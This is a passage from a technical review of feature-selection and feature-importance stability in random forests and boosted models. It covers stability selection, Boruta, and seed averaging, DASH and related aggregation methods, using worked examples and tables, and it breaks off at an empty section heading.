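Gou and colleagues' genetic algorithm is simpler than Ding and colleagues' version and, as they describe it, has no population or crossover. Each iteration picks one feature at random and decides whether to add it to the subset or drop it, and the search stops once performance has not changed for 500 iterations. They repeated the search 500 times because single runs ended in local optima, meaning subsets that no single change improves although better ones exist. They are unusual in plainly acknowledging that the selected subset is unstable.

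Taking the best of 500 runs is a sensible way to get a good predictor, but it does not make the list of selected features reproducible. Another 500 runs could produce a different list with almost the same score. When Gou and colleagues removed each of the 48 features in turn, the Matthews correlation coefficient fell by at most 0.0146 from the full model's 0.744, which suggests that many other subsets would score almost as well. Gou and colleagues could have counted how often each feature appeared in the 500 subsets, but they do not report this.

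Their accuracy figures are much more reliable than Ding and colleagues'. The final model, which used gradient boosting, was right 87.2% of the time in cross-validation and 85.6% of the time on the 20% of examples held out for testing. The gap is small even though the search must have tried at least 250,000 subsets, some 40 times as many as one of Ding and colleagues' runs, because there was far more data. With 10,292 training examples, the chance error in a subset's accuracy is about 0.3 points, compared with about 4 points for 90 molecules, so chance could inflate the best score much less. The test accuracy may still be slightly too high, since the random split can put changes to the same protein in both the training and test sets. The model also recognised 87.3% of 314 function-altering changes that a protein database added later.

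### Other ways to combine a forest with a search

*PredLnc-GFStack*, a tool for recognising a type of RNA that does not code for proteins, uses a random forest to score feature subsets instead of filtering the features beforehand. A subset's fitness is the forest's AUC in ten-fold cross-validation. This matches the selected features to the model that will use them, but each evaluation requires training ten forests. Unless the random seed is fixed, the same subset also gets a slightly different score each time it is evaluated, so a search that keeps its best subsets can keep one with a lucky score for many rounds.

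*Multi-Stage Feature Selection by Using Genetic Algorithms for Fault Diagnosis in Gearboxes* compared the features that a random forest and a multi-stage genetic algorithm selected from vibration signals. The forest selected 23 features from a family of signal transforms that the genetic algorithm discarded entirely. The genetic algorithm kept four simple statistics of the raw signal, and the forest kept none. Each selected 12 frequency bands, and eight of these were the same.

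Agreement was better in *Deducing corticotropin-releasing hormone receptor type 1 signaling networks from gene expression data*, a study of how cells respond to a stress hormone. A genetic algorithm selected 17 genes, of which up to 12 were among the random forest's top 50 by impurity importance and up to 11 by permutation importance. Both methods started from 387 preselected genes, so a random list of 50 would have contained about two of the 17. This is good evidence that both methods picked up the same signal in this dataset, but it does not show that either would pick the same genes from new samples.

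## Whether selecting features first makes explanations more reliable

Many analysts select features before they explain a model, because they expect a shorter list to give steadier importance scores. The argument rests on three premises:

1. Repeating the selection would give the same subset.
2. Importance scores vary less once the irrelevant and redundant features are gone.
3. An explanation of the reduced model answers the question that the user had.

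An invented table of tumour data shows how the argument can fail. Its three features are radius, size and texture, and size is an exact copy of radius, perhaps because someone exported the same measurement under two names. A boosted model gives the two copies a combined importance of 0.60, but the split between them depends on the seed. A selection step then drops one copy as redundant.

| Model | Radius | Size | Texture |
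|---|---|---|---|
| All features, seed 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| All features, seed 2 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Selection kept radius, any seed | 0.60 | – | 0.40 |
| Selection kept size, any seed | – | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If an analyst selects features once and retrains the final model a hundred times, the scores are the same every time. But chance decided which copy stayed, because nothing in the data favours either one. If the analyst repeated the selection too, radius would score 0.60 in half the runs and 0 in the other half, a standard deviation of 0.30. With both copies in the model, the standard deviation was 0.15, if the two seeds in the table are typical. Selection has therefore doubled the variation in radius's score, and readers of the explanation do not see that variation because it now occurs in the selection step.

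### Whether the same features come back

Some selection methods are fairly repeatable. *A random forest based biomarker discovery and power analysis framework* compared several methods based on random forests, on simulated and real data, and found Boruta the most stable in every scenario. For boosted trees, *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) ranked diagnosis codes in health records by how well they predict opioid use disorder. Across bootstrap samples, the top 100 codes by SHAP importance had an average Jaccard index of 0.765, so two lists shared about 87 codes. Two other methods reached 0.95 and 0.98.

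Results on gene data are much worse. Łukaszuk and Krawczuk (2024), in *Importance of feature selection stability in the classifier evaluation*, built training sets of equal size in which any two differed by a fixed number of patients, from 1 to 20. They trained four kinds of classifier on seven datasets and adjusted each to use a similar number of genes, between 20 and 60 depending on the dataset. For the random forest, they applied a cutoff to the impurity scores. The table shows the average stability of the forest and of a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, measured with a version of the Kuncheva index for sets of different sizes.

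| Dataset | Patients | Features | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 289 | 35,981 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Colorectal | 194 | 49,386 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Leukaemia | 101 | 54,675 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Liver | 165 | 47,322 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Prostate | 124 | 12,620 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Renal | 143 | 54,675 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Throat | 103 | 54,675 | 0.75 | 0.31 |

On the renal data, two forests trained on nearly the same patients shared about six of their 25 genes. Replacing a single patient could change the list, and the first few replacements changed it most. Accuracy barely differed, so measuring it would not have revealed the instability.

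The forest was probably less stable partly because it had only 100 trees for up to 54,675 genes. Łukaszuk and Krawczuk fixed its seed, but changing one patient can still alter an early split, after which the same random numbers apply to different nodes. Penalised logistic regression has an advantage here because it has almost no random steps. A larger forest would narrow the gap, though by how much is unclear. Stability does not guarantee accuracy, since logistic regression was both the most stable and the least accurate classifier on the throat data.

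*Gene selection and classification of microarray data using random forest* describes a similar problem with a method that removes genes step by step. The genes selected on the full data were rarely selected in more than half of the bootstrap samples. Changing the number of trees made little difference, which suggests that the instability comes from sampling variation.

On the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues report 94% instability for a "Boruta-like" method, compared with 41% for SHAP importance. These percentages are the share of feature pairs whose order was unstable across 50 models. The 30 features form 435 pairs, of which 411 were unstable for the Boruta-like score and 180 for SHAP importance. If Boruta confirmed all 30 features in every run and a score then ordered them at random, every pair would be unstable although the selected set never changed. The 94% is therefore a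 good reason not to rank features by such a score, but it is no evidence about whether Boruta would select the same features again.

Caraker and colleagues also conclude that correlation between features drives the instability, whatever the scoring method. Correlation may well contribute, but the method matters too, since the Boruta-like score had 231 more unstable pairs than SHAP importance on the same data.

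*A Robust and Accurate Method for Feature Selection and Prioritization*, which introduced a rival to Boruta, gives a better figure for selected sets. Of all the features that Boruta selected at least once in 30 bootstrap samples, it selected 58% consistently on leukaemia data, 51% on blood-cell data, 35% on psoriasis data and 22% on lung cancer data. This is a harsh measure, because a gene selected once in 30 runs counts as much as one selected every time. Even so, the most stable method of its kind can still select many features that it would not select again on another sample.

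Hamer and Dupont think the most likely causes of unstable feature selection in biomedical data are too few examples per feature and redundancy between features. No selection method can fix the first problem.

### Whether the remaining scores are steadier

Selecting features first should make scores steadier because each remaining feature gets more splits. If a forest's 10,000 splits are spread over 5,000 features, each feature's score depends heavily on whether it happens to get one split or four. With 50 features, each gets 200 on average, so chance matters far less. Removing copies of a feature also ends the competition for splits, as it did for radius and size.

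*TangledFeatures* (2025) has the most favourable results. It tests a selection method designed for highly correlated features by predicting how a molecule's backbone twists from many overlapping distances. Across bootstrap samples, the SHAP rankings were almost identical with this method but fluctuated strongly with recursive elimination or a penalised regression. Recursive elimination often kept different redundant distances each time. The choice of selection method therefore matters a great deal, at least on this task. However, the paper compares selection methods with each other, so it does not measure how much steadier the scores are than those of a model with all the features.

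Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024), in *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, asked whether a weak model can still rank its features correctly. They weakened random forests by removing either examples or features, then compared the feature ranking, averaged over 100 bootstrap samples, with the original ranking. Their three synthetic datasets had 10,000 examples and 20 independent features with steadily increasing weights.

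On the synthetic data, removing features did not change the importance ranking of the rest, even when the AUC fell to between 0.6 and 0.7. Removing examples disrupted the ranking, and the disruption grew quickly once the AUC fell below 0.8. In one comparison, a forest with only 10 features had an AUC of 0.62 and clearly separated scores, while a forest with only 10 examples had a higher AUC, 0.68, but widely scattered scores.

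On six medical datasets, removing features and removing examples both changed the order of feature importance. Removing features changed it less on three datasets and more on the other three. Only two of these differences were statistically significant, one in each direction. When Lee and colleagues removed correlated features beforehand, the comparison mostly shifted in favour of removing features.

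This supports a narrower claim than the one needed to justify feature selection. Lee and colleagues removed the most important features first, whereas selection removes the least important. They showed that the remaining features can keep their order when strong ones are missing, provided the features are nearly independent and there are plenty of examples. They did not show that scores become more stable than in the full model. Most of the instability comes from having too few examples, and selecting features does not increase their number.

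Plechta (2026), in *Feature Reduction in Random Forests with SHAP-Based Importance Scores*, started with 9, 16 and 95 features on three datasets and, as is usual, repeatedly dropped those with the lowest SHAP importance and retrained the forest. The top of the ranking stayed much the same, but lower features often changed places as others were removed. A cutoff usually falls among those lower features, so which ones are kept depends on the order of removal.

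Plechta's experiment used one fixed seed and 20 trees, and she leaves variation between training runs to future work. The stable top ranks therefore show that the leading features do not depend on the weak ones, but not that another seed would rank them the same way. Her accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. On the 95-feature company bankruptcy dataset, accuracy was 96.7% with all the features and 96.5% with only one. Bankruptcy is rare, so a forest that nearly always predicted survival could do about as well.

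Importance scores can be unstable even when the selected subset is stable. In one case from Hamer and Dupont's experiments, the selected subsets had a stability of 0.72, but the 15 most often selected features carried only about a quarter of the importance, and the most important features kept changing. A measure that weights each feature by its importance gave a stability of 0.21.

Scores can also be stable but wrong. Suppose that none of 5,000 genes is related to a disease, and an analyst keeps the 50 with the highest scores. These are the genes with the strongest chance associations in this group of patients. Every forest retrained on the same patients will find those associations again, so the 50 scores will look reproducible until the analyst tests them on new patients.

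### What question the reduced model answers

Explaining a reduced model makes the most sense when it is the model in use. If a bank decides on loans with a ten-feature model, only those ten features can affect a decision, so their scores cover every feature the model uses. *RobustModelMaker* distinguishes selection, which determines which features enter a model, from SHAP and permutation importance, which describe how the fitted model uses them.

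Even a stable explanation of a minimal set of features is likely to mislead a biologist who wants to know which pathways are involved in a disease. If radius and size were two genes that are always active together, the reduced model would give one of them a score of 0.60 and leave the other out. The laboratory would then test only the gene that was kept, although the other might be the cause of the disease. Degenhardt, Seifert and Szymczak (2017), in *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets*, recommend a minimal set of features when the aim is prediction, and methods that look for all relevant features when the aim is to find the biological pathways involved.

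Selection can also change which feature ranks first. A large random forest would rank texture first at 0.40, with radius and size at about 0.30 each. After selection removes one of these two copies, the other would have 0.60 and texture would rank second. Both rankings are correct for their own models, but an analyst who reports only one doesn't show that the ranking depends on how the table was prepared.

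SHAP importance does not directly show which features can be discarded either. Zheng and Raskutti (2026) point out in *MinShap* that a feature can get a positive SHAP value even if it adds nothing once the other features are known. They propose scoring each feature by its smallest contribution across all combinations of the other features, instead of its average contribution. This works well for a feature that repeats information from a better one. But when two features are exact copies, like radius and size, the smallest contribution of each is zero because neither adds anything once the other is known, so applying the rule to both at once would discard both.

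### Repeating the whole analysis

Wallisch, Dunkler and colleagues (2020), in *Selection of variables for multivariable models*, note that selection can itself add variability, which analysts often ignore. To measure it, the analyst has to repeat the whole analysis, including the selection, on resampled data and report how often each feature was selected. The analyst should also name the discarded features that could have replaced the selected ones.

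Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, gave a formal version of the repetition:

1. Draw a random half of the examples, without replacement.
2. Run the selection method on that half and record which features it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times. A feature's selection probability is the share of halves on which the method selected it.
4. Keep the features whose selection probability reaches a cutoff, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

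If the method has a setting, such as penalty strength, the analyst can try several values and use each feature's highest selection probability across them.

The advantage over an ordinary cutoff is a limit on false selections. If the method selects q of the p features on average, and the cutoff is π, then

expected number of useless features kept ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × p).

With 1,000 genes, 20 selected each time and a selection-frequency cutoff of 0.9, the upper limit on the expected number of falsely selected genes is 400/(0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5. Lowering the cutoff to 0.6 raises the limit to 2.

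The limit comes from considering pairs of halves that have no examples in common. Under the assumptions below, the method selects a useless feature on one half with probability at most q/p, and on both halves with probability at most (q/p)². A feature selected on a share π of all halves must be selected on both halves in at least a share 2π − 1 of the pairs, or 80% if π is 90%. A useless feature is selected on both halves in at most a share (q/p)² of pairs on average, so the probability that its share reaches 2π − 1 is at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1). Multiplying by the number of useless features, which is at most p, gives the limit.

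Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 bacterial samples with 4,088 genes, where the outcome was vitamin B2 production. They shuffled the values of all but six genes, so only those six could be related to the outcome. An ordinary penalised regression (the lasso), tuned by cross-validation, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all among the six unshuffled ones. A version that also varied the penalty on each gene at random ranked all six above every shuffled gene.

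The limit on false selections assumes that the method does no worse than random guessing and is equally likely to select any useless feature. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that real data may violate the second assumption, although their numerical examples stayed within the limit. Tree ensembles are likely to violate it because they favour features that have many possible splits or are correlated with useful ones. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) applies stability selection to boosting and relies on the same assumption.

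The limit on false selections is also useful only if the method selects few features at a time. In each run, *RobustModelMaker* selects the half of the features with importance above the median, and it keeps those selected in at least 70% of runs. With 100 features, the limit is 2,500/(0.4 × 100) = 62.5 false selections, which is too high to offer real protection. The procedure still measures how repeatable the selection is, and it avoids selection bias by repeating the selection inside each outer fold of a nested cross-validation.

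Dividing the data into two separate halves also tests agreement between feature lists more realistically than leaving out a tenth of the data at a time, because the halves share no patients. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) builds its version of stability selection on such pairs and proves that the limit holds for any number of pairs, even one. But each half has only half the examples, so selection probabilities can understate how stable the method would be on the full data.

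Computing time is usually manageable. Running the two-stage method of Ding and colleagues on 100 halves of the data would require about 600,000 subset evaluations, each on half the usual number of examples.

### When copies split the vote

Stability selection on its own fails on the tumour table. It would select each copy on about half of the samples and texture on all of them. With a cutoff of 0.6, it would keep only texture and drop the copies, which carry the strongest signal in the data.

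Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved that when two features are equally good, nearly identical measurements of the same hidden quantity, the lasso tends to select one or the other with equal probability. In a simulation with 200 examples, ten features each had a correlation of 0.9 with a hidden quantity that strongly affected the outcome. Ten other features had weaker effects of their own, and 80 were noise. Any of the ten correlated features would have been the best single choice for prediction, yet many of the weaker features had higher selection probabilities.

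To remedy this, Faletto and Bien count how often the method selects at least one member of a group, an option Meinshausen and Bühlmann had already mentioned. For radius and size, it selects at least one of them 100% of the time. Faletto and Bien then replace the group with a weighted average of its members, which can give more weight to those selected more often.

The analyst first has to know which features belong together, and joint selection frequencies help with this. If radius and size were each selected independently in half the runs, they would appear together in 25% of them. If they never appear together and one of them always appears, they are almost certainly substitutes. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* describes this case and recommends checking how the inclusion of one variable depends on another. The correlation matrix is a simpler check. *Predicting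 Step 2 CK Performance Using Automated Feature Selection and Nested Cross-Validation*, a study of scores on a US medical licensing exam, reselected the best four predictors in 5,000 bootstrap samples and compared the selection frequencies with the correlations between predictors.

Selection frequencies alone can fail to show that one feature, such as size, is an exact copy of another, such as radius. If radius comes first in the table and the software breaks ties by taking the first column, radius will be selected in every run and size in none. Shuffling the columns before each run reveals the tie, as does replacing radius with size in the finished model and checking whether its accuracy changes.

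For the tumour data, a useful report would list both texture and "radius or size" as selected in 100% of the runs, and note that radius and size were each chosen about half the time and never together. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) presents software that does something similar for DNA and RNA sequences. It fits many small interpretable models, reduces each to ten features and checks how often the features are selected on 100 random halves of the data. It also merges features that express the same property. In a study of where a gene-silencing mark first returns to mouse DNA, some models measured the density of CpG sites (a C followed by a G) as a raw count, while others used measures such as the ratio to the expected count. The software reported these as one finding. CpG density alone reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with at most 0.87 for the ten-feature models.

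## Averaging importance over many trained models

Feature selection removes either radius or size so that the two no longer compete for importance, while averaging keeps both. The analyst trains M models independently on the same data with different random seeds, calculates each model's importance scores, and averages the scores for each feature. If the averages of two features are too close to separate, the analyst reports a tie. This simple version is known as seed averaging or reseeding.

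In the invented tumour table, radius's score had a standard deviation of 0.15 across seeds. The average over 25 models has a standard deviation of 0.03, and radius and size both average about 0.30. Texture still ranks above each of them, so the analyst has to add up the group's scores to see how much the group matters.

### How many models an order needs

Take two features, and let Δ be the average gap between their scores and σ the standard deviation of that gap from one model to the next. The average gap over M independent models has a standard deviation of σ/√M. If it is roughly normal, the chance that the averages come out in the wrong order is

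Φ(−Δ√M/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 5% or less when Δ√M/σ is at least 1.645, which rearranges to

M ≥ 2.71 × σ²/Δ².

The number of models depends only on the ratio of the gap to its variation:

| Δ/σ | Chance that one model has the wrong order | Models needed for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 11 |
| 0.35 | 36% | 22 |
| 0.15 | 44% | 120 |
| 0.05 | 48% | 1,080 |

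In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues apply the formula to the largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei in the breast cancer data. The ratio is about 0.15, so the pair needs 2.71/0.0225, or about 120 models. Their measurements fit the formula only partly. With 25 models, the formula gives a 23% chance of the wrong order, so two separate averages would disagree 35% of the time, fairly close to the 29.8% flip rate they report. With 50 models, the formula predicts disagreement 25% of the time, but they report no flips. One possible explanation is that they trained only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 used the same models and gave the same order.

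They suggest estimating Δ and σ from a pilot run of five models. This works for large gaps but not small ones, because the estimate of Δ has a standard error of 0.45σ, three times the gap between perimeter and area.

An order is "wrong" here if it differs from the one that infinitely many seeds would produce on this table. If two features have the same average score, Δ is zero and adding models cannot settle their order. Caraker and colleagues divide the average gap by its standard error, σ/√M, and call the pair unstable if the result is below 1.96. For perimeter and area, the expected result with 25 models is 0.75, so the pair usually counts as a tie.

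The tie rule is stricter than the model-number formula. With 120 models, the expected value of the test statistic is 1.64, and the rule still gives a tie about 62% of the time. Separating the pair in 80% of attempts would take about 350 models. The rule also wrongly ranks about 5% of exactly tied pairs, however many models the analyst trains.

### DASH in five steps

DASH, or Diversified Aggregation of SHAP, is a more elaborate version for gradient boosting. In the first-mover paper, Caraker and colleagues describe five steps:

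1. Train 200 XGBoost models with randomly drawn settings. Each tree sees only 10% to 50% of the features, which makes different models rely on different members of a correlated group.
2. Discard models that predict clearly worse than the best one on validation data. On real datasets, the limit is 5% worse.
3. Start with the best model and repeatedly add the one whose use of the features differs most from that of the models already chosen. Stop at 30 models, or earlier if the rest are too similar.
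4. Calculate the SHAP values of the chosen models on examples kept out of training, and average them.
5. For each feature, divide the spread of its SHAP values across the models by its average importance. A high result, called the Feature Stability Index, is a warning that the score depends on the model.

The index divides by importance, so unimportant features tend to get high values. In simulations, its rank correlation with true importance was about −0.99, so it mostly reproduced the importance ranking in reverse. Caraker and colleagues also plot the index against importance and split the plot at the two medians, which puts half of the features on the unstable side in any dataset, even one where instability isn't a problem.

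### Nine methods on simulated data

The main benchmark used 5,000 simulated examples and 50 features in ten groups of five. The outcome was a weighted sum of the group averages plus noise, with weights falling from 2.0 for the strongest group to 0 for the weakest. Caraker and colleagues drew a new dataset for each of 50 repetitions and measured stability as the average Spearman correlation between the SHAP rankings from different repetitions. These are the results when features in the same group had a correlation of 0.9:

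| Method | Models explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| One very large boosted model, about 15,000 trees | 1 | 0.938 |
| The very large model, tuned | 1 | 0.948 |
| One boosted model with 2,000 trees | 1 | 0.956 |
| Best of 30 tuned models (standard practice) | 1 | 0.958 |
| Best of 200 tuned models | 1 | 0.964 |
| Average over the most accurate of the 200 models | up to 30 | 0.976 |
| Average over a random choice of the accurate models | 30 | 0.976 |
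| Reseeding with fixed settings | 30 | 0.977 |
| DASH | about 12 | 0.977 |

Every method that averaged over separately trained models beat every method that explained a single model. Reseeding did as well as DASH, so the varied settings and the search for dissimilar models added nothing to stability here. DASH spread credit within groups slightly more evenly than a random choice of accurate models did, but its advantage over reseeding was not statistically significant.

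The differences look small partly because Spearman correlation depends little on the order of features within groups. A method that always ranked the ten groups correctly but shuffled the five features within each group at random would have a Spearman correlation of 0.990 between runs, higher than any figure in the table. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how often features from different groups change places, for instance when a model gives one member of a weak group more importance than the members of a stronger group that it rarely uses.

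The overlap between the top fives is more informative. It was 0.92 for reseeding, 0.86 for DASH, 0.55 for the best of 30 tuned models and 0.43 for the very large model. The difference between reseeding and DASH was not significant. The five features in the strongest group should always fill the top five, but in single models they often didn't.

The very large model is meant to show that sequential training causes the instability, but it also predicted worse, with an error of 0.733 compared with 0.591 for DASH. No model can have an error below 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise in the outcome. After subtracting the squared error due to this noise, the very large model's squared error was nearly three times that of DASH. Its poorer predictions probably account for part of its instability.

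When the outcome included squares, a product and a sine wave, every method became less stable. At a correlation of 0.9, the best tuned model scored 0.811, reseeding 0.857 and DASH 0.887. At a correlation of 0.5, the three scores were within 0.01 of each other. Feature importance really does differ between models that learn different interactions, and averaging a small sample of models does not remove these differences.

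### Results on real data

For the real datasets, Caraker and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed only the seeds, so these figures leave out sampling variation:

| Method | Breast cancer (30 features) | Superconductors (81 features) | California house prices (8 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.376 | 0.840 | 0.969 |
| One very large boosted model | – | 0.721 | – |
| Reseeding | 0.862 | 0.924 | 0.977 |
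| Random choice of accurate models | 0.919 | 0.968 | – |
| DASH | 0.925 | 0.964 | 0.978 |

The jump from 0.376 to 0.925 on the breast cancer data is the largest in the paper, and averaging alone could account for most of it. If the scores from two single runs have a correlation of 0.376, the averages of two sets of 30 runs should have a correlation of about

30 × 0.376 / (1 + 29 × 0.376) = 0.95.

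This is only a rough check, because the formula applies to scores and the table to ranks. Training 200 tuned models and explaining the best one did not help. It gave 0.339, because so many models were nearly equal that the best one differed from run to run.

Here DASH did beat reseeding, by 0.063. Choosing randomly among the accurate models came within 0.006 of DASH, so the gain over reseeding probably comes from varying the settings and restricting the features each tree sees. The search for dissimilar models contributed little. On the superconductor data it slightly reduced stability, since averaging the most accurate models instead reached 0.976. On house prices, the difference between DASH and the tuned model was not significant.

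The superconductor result is also better evidence against very large boosted models than the simulation is, because poor predictions can hardly explain the very large model's lower stability. Its error was less than 2% higher than that of the best tuned model (9.36 compared with 9.22), yet its stability fell from 0.840 to 0.721.

### What averaging over seeds leaves behind

To separate the two sources of variation, Caraker and colleagues drew seven simulated datasets and trained models with the same seven seeds on each, 49 combinations in all. They then divided the variance of the importance scores into a part that follows the dataset, a part that follows the seed, and a remainder that depends on the combination:

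| Source of variance | Best tuned model | DASH |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.588 (37.6%) | 0.405 (73.6%) |
| Seed | 0.636 (40.6%) | 0.089 (16.2%) |
| Combination of the two | 0.341 (21.8%) | 0.056 (10.2%) |
| Total | 1.565 | 0.550 |

The variance caused by the seed fell by 86%. Its share of the total variance fell less, from 40.6% to 16.2%, because the total also shrank. The paper reports a 60% reduction, which is the fall in the share. Nearly three quarters of the remaining variance comes from the data, and training more models cannot remove it. Even if DASH had eliminated all the other variance, about a quarter of the original total would be left.

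This matters for reading the flip rates in *The Attribution Impossibility*. There, Caraker and colleagues simulated 1,000 examples with ten features in two groups of five and counted how often two features from the same group changed places:

| Method | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 16.0% | 16.4% | 18.7% | all |
| DASH, 25 models | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.7% | all |
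| Confidence intervals | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% | about 55% |

The confidence-interval method does not rank two features if the intervals around their scores overlap. Its flip rate covers only the pairs it ranked, so it is not comparable with the other two rows. A fairer test would also leave out DASH's near-ties. Two other methods, which resample the explained examples but keep the same model, had the same flip rates as a single model, as one would expect. According to the paper's summary, flip rates are below 1% with at least 25 models, but the measured rates are three to four times that.

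Even with a flip rate of 3.7%, the order of features within a group may be an accident of this one table. If the five features matter equally, as the theory behind DASH assumes, they have no true order, and the order that 25 models agree on must come from chance patterns, such as one feature having a slightly stronger correlation with the outcome among these 1,000 examples. Two teams with different samples would disagree about the order of two such features half the time. The tie rule doesn't protect against this when only the seeds vary, because it measures disagreement between models trained on the same data.

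### Resampling the data as well

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, change the training examples along with the model. Their method trains a model on a bootstrap sample, calculates SHAP values for the out-of-bag examples, and adds up their absolute sizes for each feature. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of scores for every feature. The ranking then uses

RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) × m²/s,

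where P₀ is the share of runs in which the feature scored exactly zero, m is the median of its nonzero scores and s is the standard deviation of its scores. Features rank high if models use them often, give them large scores and agree on the size of those scores.

The simulation had 600 examples and 1,000 features, ten of which affected the outcome. With 1,000 bootstrap runs, RoSHAP ranked eight of the ten in its top 12, and the lowest-ranked of the ten was 85th. With only ten runs, it still ranked eight in the top 12, but the lowest-ranked was 317th. SHAP values from a single model ranked five in the top 12 and were zero for the strongest feature.

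Xiang and colleagues justify using few runs with a proof that a feature's total score is approximately normal, so its centre and spread describe it well. The proof assumes that the SHAP values of different examples are independent. But within one run, all the values come from the same model, and if its trees never split on a feature, that feature's values are all zero. The simulations are better support than the proof, since the distributions looked roughly normal for strong features.

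The simulation compares RoSHAP only with scores from single runs, so it cannot show whether the formula does better than a plain average over the same bootstrap runs. That is doubtful for correlated features, because the formula lowers a feature's score when a substitute makes its importance vary across runs. Suppose radius has a median score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.15 because it shares credit with size. Its RoSHAP score is 0.30²/0.15 = 0.6. A much weaker feature with a median of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.01 gets 0.10²/0.01 = 1.0 and ranks higher.

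Resampling shows how much the scores depend on the sample, but averaging the scores over the resamples does not remove that dependence. Every resample is drawn from the same patients, so the average still reflects whatever is peculiar to those patients.

### Averaging the predictions instead of the scores

The analyst can also average the models' predictions, treat the result as one large model, and calculate importance once. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* that, for some kinds of score, this is more accurate than averaging importance across models.

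One importance score is the rise in error after dropping a feature and refitting. Suppose a patient's outcome is 10, and two models predict 9 and 11 with the feature and 6 and 10 without it. The first model's squared error rises from 1 to 16 and the second's falls from 1 to 0, so their scores are 15 and −1, which average 7. The averaged predictions are 10 with the feature and 8 without it, so the combined model's score is 4 − 0 = 4. Averaging the models' scores gives a different answer from scoring the combined model because the errors are squared.

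The argument for the second answer starts from the aim of the exercise, which is to learn how much the best possible predictor would lose without the feature. A trained model is always somewhat worse than the best possible one. This shortfall affects both errors in the subtraction, and by different amounts, so it distorts the score. Averaging the scores of many models leaves the typical shortfall in place, whereas averaging predictions reduces it. Under simplifying assumptions, Paillard and colleagues show that combining B models multiplies the error in the score by

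ρ + (1 − ρ)/B,

where ρ is the correlation between the models' outputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55. The derivation assumes that the systematic errors of the models with and without the feature cancel, which they need not do exactly.

In experiments on three artificial functions with 20 features, the combined model gave more accurate scores than averaging the scores of separate models, and it separated relevant from irrelevant features better. Averaging the scores sometimes gave lower variance, which could make it look more stable, but its bias was much larger. Across cross-validation folds, however, the combined model ranked features more consistently.

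Paillard and colleagues then predicted body mass index from blood proteins for 46,382 people in the UK Biobank. They used ten boosted models with different settings, each trained on its own bootstrap sample. The combined model explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for the average single model. Two proteins with known links to insulin and fat mass stood out in the combined model's scores. When the researchers averaged the ten models' scores instead, these proteins' error bars largely overlapped zero.

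Caraker and colleagues reject the advice to explain a single large ensemble, which they attribute to Paillard, and cite their own benchmark against it. For this purpose they tested two boosted models, one with 2,000 trees and one with about 15,000, each trained in a single sequence. The benchmark is a good argument against adding trees to one boosted model, but it does not test the proposal by Paillard and colleagues to average the predictions of separately trained models.

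SHAP values are additive across models, so the average of a patient's SHAP values equals the SHAP value of the averaged model, provided all the models use the same reference examples. Step 4 of DASH averages the values patient by patient before taking absolute sizes, so it explains the averaged model, as Paillard and colleagues recommend. *The Attribution Impossibility* defines DASH differently, as the average of each model's finished importance scores. If a feature raises one patient's prediction by 3 in one model and lowers it by 1 in another, its size for that patient is 1 under the step 4 definition and 2 under the definition in *The Attribution Impossibility*.

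For permutation importance, Paillard and colleagues find that averaging the models' scores and scoring the combined model give similar results in theory. The same model produces the errors before and after shuffling, so its shortfall cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Their proof requires training data everywhere in the feature space, which rules out strongly correlated features. Suppose one linear model uses only radius and another uses only its exact copy, size. If shuffling radius raises the first model's squared error by 1, the average of the two scores is 0.5. In the combined model, radius has half the weight and scores only 0.25, so combining the models first dilutes its importance more. The artificial datasets had correlations of 0.3 at most, so tests on them could not show this effect.

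Whichever average analysts report, they need each model's scores to find ties, because a combined model gives only one set of scores, which doesn't show how much scores vary between models.

### When the mean is a poor choice

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that the mean has the smallest variance of any unbiased way to combine the scores, using a bound that holds for normally distributed scores. If extreme scores are common, other averages can have lower variance. For example, the median has half the variance of the mean in large samples from a double-exponential distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal.

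One bad model can also distort the mean. If a feature scores 0.1 in 24 models and 10 in one corrupted model, the mean is about 0.5 but the median is still 0.1. For normally distributed scores, however, the median needs about 57% more models than the mean for the same precision, or 40 instead of 25. A compromise is to discard the highest and lowest 5% of the scores and average the rest, which needs only about 3% more models than the mean if the scores are normally distributed.

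However, the median fails in the case that seed averaging is supposed to fix. In the tumour example, radius scores either 0.45 or 0.15 in each model. With 25 models, its median is 0.45 if at least 13 of them give it the higher score and 0.15 otherwise, so two analysts would get opposite answers half the time. Adding models would not help. Analysts should plot the scores before replacing the mean with the median. Two separate clusters suggest that features are interchangeable, in which case the mean is the better choice, while a few isolated extremes suggest faulty models.

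The retraining scheme of Vos and colleagues uses votes instead of a mean. For each subject, it trains up to 400 forests on all the others and records the set of top features whenever a forest classifies that subject correctly. It then selects the sets that occur most often. Voting reduces the effect of extreme scores but discards how far apart the features' scores are, and keeping only the successful forests makes the result depend on which ones happened to be right. For the 683 examples in their breast cancer data, the scheme needs up to 273,200 forests.

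### What averaging costs

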